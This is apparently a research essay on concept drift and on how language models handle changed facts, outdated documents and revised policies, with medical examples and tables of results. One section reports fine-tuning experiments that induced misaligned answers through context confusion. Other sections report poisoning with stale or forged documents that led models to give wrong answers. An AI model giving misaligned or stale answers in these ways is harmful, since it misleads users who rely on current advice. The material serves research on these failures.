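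If the context is the calendar date, the test cases and live cases never overlap, because all the test cases come from before deployment and all the live ones from after it. A classifier that sees the date can separate them perfectly, so every test case gets a weight of zero. In weighted conformal prediction, the weight of the new input has no upper limit, so all the probability is placed on an infinite score. The prediction set then contains every possible response, so it includes the correct one but is useless. The first bound of Ben-David and colleagues is also useless here, because its d(p, q) term reaches its maximum of 2 and an error rate can't exceed 1.

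Statisticians who estimate treatment effects from records, without a randomised trial, face the same trade-off. They need to include every variable that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. They also need overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that adding variables makes it more plausible that all the relevant ones are included, but makes overlap harder to achieve. They prove that a strict form of overlap limits how far treated and untreated patients can differ in the average values of their variables, and that the limit tightens as the number of variables grows. The average difference has to be close to zero when there are many variables, according to the textbook *A First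 Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

Test cases and live cases are like the two groups of patients. Each detail a developer adds to the context C makes it more plausible that P(Y|X,C) is fixed, but less likely that the test data contain the combinations of input and context that occur in use.

A coarser context can help. If the developer uses the season instead of the date, cases from last January and next January share a context. The developer could also describe the context by its content. If the assistant receives the text of the guideline, and the correct dose is always the one in the text, then test cases with a hundred other guidelines are evidence about a guideline not yet written. But this assumes that the assistant will read the new text as accurately as the old ones, and importance weights can't justify that assumption.

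### Contexts that nobody recorded

The formula doesn't help a developer who doesn't know c. Suppose the data don't include the clinics' guidelines, and the developer finds from new labels that "4 grams" is now correct 10% of the time instead of 80%. Perhaps most clinics have switched guidelines, or perhaps the clinics were never divided by guideline, and experts who disagreed about the dose have since changed their minds. Both explanations would produce the same records of X and Y. Barboza and colleagues call the first kind of event confounder drift and the second target drift, in which the rule that produces Y from its causes changes. They note that when the context is unobserved, observational data alone can't establish that the rule has stayed fixed.

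*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) offers a partial solution by giving conditions under which a developer can recover the weights q(u)/p(u) for a hidden context u. Its last step inverts a confusion matrix, as the black box method of Lipton and colleagues does, but this matrix relates contexts to inputs. The matrix is invertible only if different contexts produce different mixes of inputs. When clinics on both guidelines ask identically worded questions, the inputs don't reveal which guideline applies, and the method cannot recover the weights. The derivation also divides by p(u|x), so every context must already occur in the old data.

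Reddy and colleagues tested how much a substitute for the hidden variable helps. In their simulation, Y depended on X and on a hidden U whose average differed between environments. A regression on X alone predicted that Y falls as X rises, although within each environment Y rises with X. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and spread, corrected the direction of the predicted relationship. Adding a variable correlated with U brought the predictions closer to those of a model that could see U itself. For the drug question, the clinic's address might serve as such a variable if regions switch guidelines together.

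The early drift programs worked out the context from their mistakes. One of Widmer and Kubat's programs cut its window of trusted examples by 20% when its accuracy fell below a threshold and was still falling, and another then checked whether a stored set of old rules fitted better. Widmer later built two systems that learn which features signal the context, and he reports in *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning* (1997) that this can raise accuracy substantially. All of these programs learn on-line, receiving the correct answer immediately after each prediction. An assistant that answers a clinic's question usually gets no such feedback.

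Training on human preferences has a related problem. Developers ask people which of two responses is better, then make the language model more helpful by training it towards the preferred ones. These judgments can also depend on a hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method combines the hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, averaged over the voters.

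The drug example shows why the mix of contexts then matters. Suppose raters rank three responses: "4 grams", "3 grams" and "it depends on your guideline". A response gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Raters on the old guideline put "4 grams" first and "3 grams" last, raters on the new one do the reverse, and both put "it depends" second. If 60% are on the old guideline, "4 grams" averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, "it depends" averages 1 and "3 grams" averages 0.8. If 40% are on the old guideline, "3 grams" wins instead. The trained model learns one ranking, which reflects the mix of raters during training, and "it depends", the response that is safe under both guidelines, comes second either way.

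### When the premise cannot be false

If the day is added to the input as context, any change in the correct responses can be described by a fixed rule. Suppose the correct responses follow one rule today, an unrelated rule tomorrow and a third the day after. Let f_t be the rule on day t, and define g(x, t) = f_t(x). Then g never changes, and P(Y|X,T) is fixed, where T is the day. Because this works for any sequence of rules, no evidence could contradict the claim that P(Y|X,T) is fixed, and the claim gives no information about tomorrow's answers.

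Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use this construction in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. They attach a time stamp to every example, which gives a single "holistic distribution" over data and times, but they describe adding time as a solution only "from a purely formal point of view". The change remains as a statistical dependence between the data and time, and a changing P(Y|X) becomes a dependence of Y on time among examples with the same X.

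Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which variables are included as much as on the facts. Barboza and colleagues treat a patient's growing resistance to a drug as a change in the relation between dose and effect. If the doctor adds "degree of resistance" to the patient's record, the relation between dose, resistance and effect may well be constant, in which case only the mix of patients has changed. Anyone free to keep adding variables until the relation is constant can describe almost any change as a change in the mix of cases.

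The premise is testable only if at least two cases can share the same context. For example, a single clinic on the new guideline where the right answer is 2 grams would refute the claim that the answer is 3 grams for clinics on that guideline. If the context includes an exact time stamp, no two cases share it, so no pair of cases could refute the premise. A developer who relies on the premise should therefore be able to name the context, say what values it takes, and say which observation would count against the premise.

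Helmbold and Long, in learning theory work cited by Widmer and Kubat, observe that a learner can't track a concept from a stream of examples if the concept may change without restriction. In their extreme case, the concept switches at random after every example between "everything counts" and "nothing counts", and no learner could do better than guessing. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) similarly concludes that no method for estimating the share of each class can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, so the model needs a further phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

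With a restriction, guarantees become possible. Let Δ be the probability that two successive versions of the concept disagree on a random example, and let ε be the largest error rate the user will accept. Helmbold and Long show that a learner can stay within ε if

```
Δ ≤ k ε² / ( d ln(1/ε) )
```

where k is a constant and d measures how complex the possible concepts are. Halving the acceptable error cuts the tolerable drift to less than a quarter. This condition can be false, which is why the result has content, and it also requires the learner to see the correct answers as they arrive.

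### Contexts that a system receives and ignores

If P(Y|X,C) is fixed, the correct response to a given X and C does not change, but the system's answers may still not depend on C, even when it receives C. For example, the assistant that always answers "4 grams" is just as wrong when the question names the new guideline.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied how a model can come to do this. They fine-tuned (trained further) four small open models on examples that recommended behaviour appropriate in one context, then asked about a context where the same behaviour is wrong. One training question asked whether a wildlife survey should filter background sounds out of its recordings, and the answer was to preserve everything. The matching test question asked whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before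 preserving background signals from people's homes. Before fine-tuning, one of the models recommended getting consent, but afterwards it recommended preserving the raw recordings.

There were three such pairs of contexts. In the gender pair, the training examples covered choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions covered equal treatment of people. In the safety pair, the examples described risky acts such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the questions concerned human safety. Each pair had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions, all written by a language model. Another model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for misalignment, with 70 or more counting as misaligned. The misalignment rates before and after fine-tuning were as follows.

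| Test questions about | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| Privacy | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 18.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

The effect was mostly confined to the matching pair. Scores on three general tests of alignment and safety hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those would probably have missed the problem. Rewording the test questions weakened the effect but did not remove it. Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to the models' internal representations, which were very similar for training and test questions, so training on one also shifted the other. When they reduced that similarity during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most settings.

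Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably lower the rate. Instructing the model to distinguish carefully between contexts lowered it by at most 6 points on the privacy questions and sometimes raised it on the others. By contrast, mixing 50 good answers from the privacy context into the training data returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. Including good answers from the relevant context in the prompt almost eliminated the problem, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. But a developer can supply such examples only after finding out which contexts the model confuses.

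Fine-tuning changed the models in this experiment but not the right answer to each question, so this was not concept shift. The questions were synthetic, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a language model did the judging. The researchers also found a smaller effect with 391 examples from Dolly, an existing set of training data, which makes it less likely that the synthetic questions caused it. The experiment does show that a model can receive a context in plain words and still respond as if it were in a different one. Researchers have run related tests with dates, validity limits and written policies.

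When P(Y|X,C) is fixed, developers can measure such failures by testing cases from each context, and can weight the results by how often each context occurs in live use. They can't tell from a test set with only one context whether the system takes context into account at all.

### Four kinds of missing context

How much the augmented input helps depends on who has the context and who controls it.

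The system may receive the context with the question, as when a clinic's software sends the guideline with each query. Test results then apply to live use in the contexts the test covered. The remaining risks are that a context has no test cases or that the system ignores the context it receives.

Sometimes the context is available but nobody supplies it. The clinic knows which guideline it follows, and the assistant's operator knows today's date, but the input contains neither. The correct response to the recorded input will keep changing until someone adds the missing item, which is often easy. An operator who logs the context without passing it to the assistant can at least use the logs to weight the test results and to see when the mix of contexts has changed.

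In other cases the developer doesn't know the context, or an opponent chooses it. For example, two people can agree on a code word whose meaning only they know. The share of such messages in the test data is a poor guide to their share in use, because the people who choose the code word can also choose when to send it, and they have a reason to pick one that the test didn't include. Without fresh labels, the developer can't estimate the share in use.

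Finally, the system itself may produce the context. Whether a quiet road is the fastest route depends on how many drivers the navigation service has already sent there. The developer can record the traffic and give it to the system. But the distribution of C during deployment depends on the model, so weights that are correct for one version are wrong for its replacement. Data from before deployment may also include no day when most drivers followed the service's advice.

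A context can move from one of these groups to another. Once moderators learn what a code word means, they can add it to the filter's instructions, and the people who use it may then agree on a new one.

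## Do language models keep up when facts change?

A language model learns facts from text that ends at a training cutoff, and some of those facts later change. When the change is public, such as a new chief executive or a revised drug label, an AI system can in principle obtain the new answer. The provider can train the model on newer text, or the system can search the web when somebody asks. Researchers have tested both methods, often with medical questions, because medical bodies publish dated revisions of their advice.

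### Stale answers and plain ignorance

A wrong answer about a changed fact may be a stale answer, one that was correct until a newer answer replaced it. It may also come from plain ignorance, if the model never learned the fact in any version. Only stale answers make an old test result too optimistic. Suppose a developer tested a system before some facts changed, and a share s of live questions now concerns those facts. On these questions the system gives the old answer with probability r and the new answer with probability c. The test counted the old answer as correct, but users need the new one, so

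```
promised error on these questions  =  1 − r
actual error on these questions    =  1 − c

rise in the overall error          =  s (r − c)
```

Answers that match neither the old fact nor the new one, including "I don't know", don't affect the difference between the live and test error rates, because the test already counted them as errors. If 5% of live questions concern changed facts, and the system gives the old answer to 80% of them and the new one to 10%, its error rate is 3.5 percentage points higher than on the test.

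*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) measured outdated answers using material from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical trials and updates them as evidence accumulates. A language model turned the aim of each review into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed make up the dataset MedChangeQA. For example, the verdict on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children changed from not enough information in 2011 to supported by 2019. The answer a careful doctor should give changed, even though the effect of antibiotics on children presumably stayed the same.

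Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, with no date given. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3, and was 39.4% for GPT-4o. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one a third of the time. With 512 questions, DeepSeek-V3's share is clearly above that, but OLMo 2's is not. Vladika and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how often a verdict is right when the model gives it with how many cases of that verdict the model finds. Random guessing would score about 33 out of 100 against either set of verdicts. The models scored between 26 and 37 against the old verdicts and between 26 and 36 against the new ones.

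So in this test r and c were probably close to each other, and much of the error looks like ignorance. The models' explanations are better evidence of staleness. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They and a physician had checked all 512 labels by hand, so label errors are unlikely to explain much. But the models date from August 2023 to January 2025, and none was the strongest available when the paper appeared in September 2025.

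A multiple-choice test can better distinguish outdated knowledge from ignorance if one of the wrong options is the old answer. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built such a test, TempoMed-Bench, from successive editions of clinical guidelines. They used language models to find editions by the same organisation on the same topic, extract recommendations that had changed, and write 721 questions. Each question names the guideline and its year. The options are that edition's recommendation, an older edition's recommendation, two plausible alternatives found in neither edition, and "I don't know". The table gives the results for five of the 14 models. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong recommendations chosen that came from the older edition.

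| Model | Right edition | Older edition | Neither edition | "I don't know" | Invalid reply | Stale share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 55% |

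If a model chose at random among the three wrong recommendations, 33% of its wrong choices would be stale. Most of GPT-5's wrong choices were stale, as it chose the older edition's advice about five times as often as the two alternatives combined. The small models' errors reflected considerable ignorance as well as staleness. GPT-4o gave fewer stale answers than GPT-5 mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. However, a language model wrote the alternatives, and a strong model may find them easier to rule out than advice that experts once gave. GPT-5 was also no longer the strongest model when the paper came out in May 2026.

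Many of these revisions were years old when the models were trained, so the test mostly shows how well training replaced old advice with new. When a fact changes after the training cutoff, a model without search can answer correctly only by inference or luck. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions about such facts correctly without search.

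All these researchers select questions whose answers have changed, so their results help estimate r and c but are of little use for estimating s, the share of live traffic affected. The Cochrane data give a rough indication for one field. Between 2000 and January 2024, the verdict changed for 512 of 13,657 distinct questions, or about 4%. The true share of outdated verdicts is probably higher, because Cochrane never updated most of the reviews.

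### No sharp drop at the training cutoff

Guan and colleagues grouped their questions by the year of the guideline and found that accuracy falls in a roughly straight line as guidelines get newer, with no sharp drop at the model's cutoff. They suggest that newer guidelines are rarer in the training text, while established ones have accumulated years of citations. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is reliable up to its cutoff and send only questions about later events to a search engine.

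Other data fit this explanation. Across the whole Cochrane collection of 16,501 reviews, average F1 scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' cutoffs were in 2023. OLMo 2's developers published its training data, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often the title of each review occurs in it. The average count falls almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, though every review they used appeared in the data at least once.

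*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found a similar gap with another method. It tested twelve models on 33 medical reversals that predate their training by years and on 87 recent ones. All twelve did well on the old reversals and worse on the recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%, GPT-4o from 100% to 76% and Qwen2.5-7B from 97% to 61%. The gap was statistically significant for ten models. Some of it may reflect a difference in difficulty, since the two sets contain different questions.

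A model's stated training cutoff is a poor guide to which of its answers are up to date, because a fact that changed a year before the cutoff may appear ten times in the training data in its new form and ten thousand times in its old one.

### Matching an answer to its year

A model might have learned both the old recommendation and the new one without connecting either to its date. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to that of the older edition, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the newer edition. GPT-5 scored 79.7% on the newer editions and 37.7% on the older ones. (The 79.7% comes from a different run than the 70.7% in the table above.) This matters for anyone who reads old medical records and needs to know what doctors should have done at the time.

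A further test used guidelines with exactly two editions and took one statement from each. Models had to say whether they agreed with each statement "according to the most recent guideline on or before" a given year, for years from 2000 to 2026. The correct pattern is to accept the old statement and reject the new one until the year of the revision, then do the reverse. GPT-5 produced this pattern in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, while three smaller models never did. In 12.7% of cases, GPT-5 preferred the new statement in every year, including years before the revision. In 78.2%, its answers switched back and forth irregularly.

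The test is strict because each case requires 54 answers, and a few stray ones may be enough to spoil the pattern. The sample is also small, since the percentages imply only about 55 cases. Still, the questions state the year, so P(Y|X,C) is fixed, and the models' answers mostly did not change with the year in the right way.

### Searching for the new answer

Search, which adds new text to the prompt, works well on simple facts. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported cutoff among their models. The facts cover drug labels, company revenues, athletes' transfers, deaths, changes of senior officers and reclassified chemicals. Every prompt included the current date. With its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 93.5% of the open-ended questions it attempted. Six other model configurations, all open-weight, received a fixed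 list of ten search results for each fact, and between 85.8% and 95.4% of their answers were correct.

The remaining stale answers come disproportionately from cases where the model read only the snippets, the short extracts on a results page. In one case the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that he was, with a link to PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. In the researchers' 1,747 test runs with Luna's own search tool, the model answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time.

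Pooled over all seven configurations with the fixed results, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model had opened a page and cited it. The difference can't be attributed to opening pages alone, because weaker models also open fewer pages. The weakest, qwen3-8b, relied on snippets in 76.0% of cases, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Staleness also varied by topic. For sports transfers, 20.2% of the open models' snippet-only answers were stale. The snippets contained the player's current club for 72% of these facts and the former club for 70%.

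An experiment with 50 player transfers gives more direct evidence of the cause. Each prompt claimed that a player belonged to his former club and asked whether this was accurate, so the correct answer was always no. The table shows how often three models agreed with the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence in the prompt | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
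|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's current Wikipedia page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

A search tool can cause stale answers as well as prevent them. The stale answers from gemma-4-31b came from memory. Search reduced them and the full page eliminated them. In all 14 of its failures with search, the model had not opened any page. For qwen3-8b, search gave much worse results than no evidence, probably because the model had rarely given a definite answer without evidence and the search snippets then supplied the old club.

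Walters and colleagues also examined three models with a technique that shows how strongly a model favours each candidate word at each layer of the network. In this test, the prompt stated the old club, and a Wikipedia page in the same prompt gave the new one. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it at the end. In gemma-4-31b, the old club stayed ahead. The page therefore made all three models favour the new answer more, but did not weaken their preference for the old one enough. Repeating the question after every opened page fixed 41 of 157 failures in a related task.

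Citations do not reliably protect users from stale answers. When Luna and the other models gave a stale answer to an open question that asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. Developers could catch these contradictions with a program that checks each answer against the page it cites. This would not require people to label new cases, because the page supplies current information that a monitor of inputs and outputs lacks.

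The main limit of this study is that it used Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, which Walters and colleagues chose for its cost. Most prompts also required Luna to give its verdict in a fixed line. In a check without search, Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 points less often with that line than in free prose, so its endorsement rates may be higher in ordinary conversation.

Models make many more errors on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions from three existing test sets. All the questions were about facts that change within days or weeks, and most required several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with it. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%. The quality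 of the search tool mattered a lot, and with DuckDuckGo instead of OpenAI's own search, GPT-5.4 scored 36.1%, worse than with no search. By the time the paper appeared in October 2026, these models were at least a generation behind the strongest.

Hu and colleagues then traced each failure with two automated tests:

1. Did the search results contain the information needed? If not, either the model had searched for the wrong thing or the search engine had missed the right page.
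2. Does the model answer correctly when it receives only the right documents? If it fails, it has misread them. If it succeeds, the model runs again with the right documents and everything else it had retrieved, and a failure now means that the other documents misled it.

Some failures involved problems both with the search and after retrieval. Problems after retrieval appeared in 88.9% of the reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while search problems appeared in 27.8% and 23.1%. The percentages and significance tests imply 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are uncertain, but problems after retrieval were clearly more common. In most cases, the models had the right page and still went wrong. Guan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system retrieved the correct guideline along with other pages but chose the wrong treatment.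 In their tests, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2.

### When the retrieved document is out of date

Retrieval can also supply an outdated document to a model that would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, with dated sources for both versions. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms, which are norms as much as facts. They first asked each model without any document. If the answer was right, they asked again with a short statement of the old advice in the prompt, and counted how often the model then answered incorrectly.

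GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly by itself, depending on the field. When given a single outdated document, it gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Four open models, tested in all four fields, lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers.

How alarming this is depends on the wording of the prompt. In the main condition, the prompt introduced the old advice as the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that obeys is doing what the operator asked, and the fault lies with whoever supplied the document. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which wording GPT-5.5 received, but they compared the two versions on two small models. With a neutral heading that gave only the document's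 year, and no instruction, a single sentence of old advice overturned 37% of correct answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 30% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%.

The same models used current documents almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the old medical advice with the new, six open models got 86 or 87 of the 87 questions right, and no correct answer became wrong. The models apparently tended to repeat what the document contained, whether or not it still held. Such a habit helps a model with poor knowledge and harms one with good knowledge, and the medical figures show by how much. Let d be the share of retrieved documents that are out of date. Retrieval breaks even when

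```
d = (right with current document − right without document)
    ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
    (right with current document − right with outdated document)

Qwen2.5-7B:   (86 − 51) / (86 − 12)  ≈  47%
GPT-5.5:      (87 − 83) / (87 −  9)  ≈   5%
```

Retrieval would help the weaker model even if nearly half of its documents were out of date, but it would hurt GPT-5.5 once more than about one in twenty were. These estimates assume that GPT-5.5 received all 87 questions, that it uses current documents as effectively as the open models did, and that an old document never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

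A warning didn't reliably help. In a separate test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each piece of medical advice was current or superseded. It called all 87 outdated statements superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When the prompt then included the outdated statement and an instruction to follow it, the model wrongly answered 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly. It could label the advice superseded when asked, but it did not apply that judgment when answering questions in a separate prompt.

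### Dates and limits of validity

In that experiment, the current and outdated documents recommended different things, so a model's behaviour could have depended on their content. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the document stayed the same. They chose 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation stopped applying.

Suppose a 2018 guideline sets a drug's maximum daily dose at 4 grams, and a new one lowers it to 3 grams in June 2022. The model receives the 2018 text, a question about the maximum dose, and two possible answers, 4 grams and 3 grams. In one version of the prompt, the question is dated 2020, when the old guideline still applied. In the other, it is dated 2024. The two versions are otherwise identical, including the order of the options. The right answer is 4 grams in the first version and 3 grams in the second.

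The researchers measured how far the answers follow the date:

```
gap  =  share of old answers while the document applies
        − share of old answers after it has lapsed
```

A model that always gives the old answer has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always gives the new answer also has a gap of 0, and one that switches correctly every time has a gap of 1.

They tested three formats. One contained only the dates. In another, a sentence added when the recommendation stopped applying, here June 2022, and in the third a small table did so. These were the gaps under neutral instructions:

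| Model | Dates only | Limit stated in a sentence | Limit stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When a sentence gave the limit, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. With a table, both switched in all 50. The smaller models improved much less.

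Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule of validity but do not infer it from ordinary dates. A simpler explanation for part of this result may be that the models did not know the advice had changed. The 2018 text and the 2024 question do not together determine whether the text still holds, since plenty of advice from 2018 does. One also has to know that a new guideline appeared in 2022. A model whose training data barely covered the change would fail with dates alone, however well it reasoned. Stating when the text stops being valid supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates.

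The internal measurements fit this reading. The researchers located parts of the two large models that carry the effect of the date to the final answer. Most of the parts they tested on fresh examples in the Qwen model, and about half in the Llama model, still had a significant effect. The same parts were active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold.

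Recording the date as context can restore a fixed P(Y|X,C), because the date by definition determines which answer is correct. But to find that answer, a system also needs to know when each rule was in force. A document from 2018 normally can't supply this, because nobody knew in 2018 when it would be replaced. Somebody has to mark the old document when the new one appears, and that mark is itself new information about the correct response.

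The four models in this experiment are from the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, which were far from the strongest in September 2026. No results exist for GPT-5.5 on this test. The near-perfect switching should carry over to stronger models, because comparing two dates is easy for them. The failure with dates alone may not carry over, since newer models' training data includes more recent reversals, and they may be more likely to treat old advice as outdated.

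### Old documents next to new ones

A search usually returns several pages, and an old one may appear beside its replacement. Hu and colleagues studied this with fixed sets of documents for their 144 questions. They started with documents that contain the answer and then added others of various kinds.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the right answer | 70.8% | 70.1% |
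| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Plus outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Plus forged pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

A near miss is a true page that answers a slightly different question. If the question is who has the most Album of the Year wins, a 2026 page that lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins is a near miss. A page that lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied at four wins is outdated, because that tie ended in February 2024.

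Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by only 6.3 points, a much smaller effect than Ahmed and colleagues measured. This is probably because their models saw only one, outdated document, while here the prompt also included the current page. A model that has both can prefer the newer one. The models do seem to use dates this way, because swapping the dates on the old and current pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. A date therefore helps a model rank two documents but is little help in judging whether a single document still applies.

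Preferring the newest page is an unreliable shortcut, however. Near misses are often newer than the page with the right answer, and adding them more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's loss, to 15.3 points. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier test sets, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. A model could have scored well on these by always choosing the latest page, and the scores would overstate its ability to handle changing facts. (The larger losses in the table come from forged pages and old pages with false new dates, which are the work of an adversary and not of time.)

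Developers can build a preference for new documents into the search. Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked search results with a score that gave equal weight to a document's similarity to the question and its year, plus a small bonus for wording that signals a replacement. Each search had one current and two outdated documents to choose from. With correct dates, re-ranking reduced the rate at which old documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in law and medicine. In law, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 70% to 61%. Without dates, the gains were small and never statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranked search never selected the current document, which was worse than ordinary search.

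### Answer keys that expire

The reference answers in test datasets can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues found errors in the reference answers of their three source datasets and attributed 86% of them to changing knowledge. In 76% of the errors, the correct answer had changed since the annotator wrote it down, and in another 10%, the page that once supported the answer no longer did.

An outdated answer key can reverse a comparison between two models. If 10 of a test's 100 answers have changed since publication, a model that gives every current answer scores 90, while one that knows only the original answers scores 100. Hu and colleagues scored their models against the original reference answers, so some of the measured errors come from the age of the key rather than from the models. They handled annotation errors separately when they traced the causes of failure.

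MedChangeQA probably has the same problem. Vladika and colleagues collected the reviews in January 2024, so the "latest verdict" is the latest as of that date. The verdict had changed at least once for a third of the questions that Cochrane had re-examined, and some of the 512 questions will have changed verdict again since. A model trained on a newer review would then be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

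One way to keep a test's answer key from going out of date is to put the date in the question, as in "according to the evidence in January 2024". But the test then gradually becomes one of historical knowledge, at which models do much worse. GPT-5's accuracy fell by more than half when it was asked about the older edition of a guideline, so a dated test would eventually underrate a model that gives good current answers.

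The other remedy is to update the answer key. Ahmed and colleagues keep a fixed version for comparisons and plan to publish new versions when advice reverses again. Walters and colleagues wrote a program that regenerates their facts from primary sources, such as company filings and drug labels, whenever someone runs it. This works because an official record shows what changed and roughly when. Still, they had to review by hand every drug claim that a language model had rewritten, and they withdrew eight of their original 233 facts after finding errors such as malformed values or the wrong person. When no official record settles a question, such as whether a joke is acceptable, people have to judge the responses again.

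## What happens when norms, laws or policies change the right response?

The right response to some requests depends on the law, the developer's policies and what people consider decent. These determine, for example, whether an assistant may describe a herbal remedy, act out a violent scene or harshly criticize a user's poem. When any of them changes, the acceptability function A_t changes, even if the request, the model and everything else stay the same.

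### Revisions with a date

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of companies' announcements, lists a fifth. The table gives the main relevant change in each revision and an invented request that it might affect.

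| Date | Change | Request it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier style of refusal | A question about a dangerous chemical, where part of the answer is harmless |
| 27 October 2025 | The guidance on self-harm now covers signs of delusion and mania, and a new section discourages language that fosters emotional reliance | "You're the only one who understands me" |
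| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 rule out, among other things, violent immersive roleplay | A 15-year-old's request to act out a knife fight |
| 18 August 2026 | New wording on false or unsupported premises | A question about an event that never happened |
| 29 October 2026 | Some default behaviours change, and most of the detailed style guidance goes | A request that leaves the format open |

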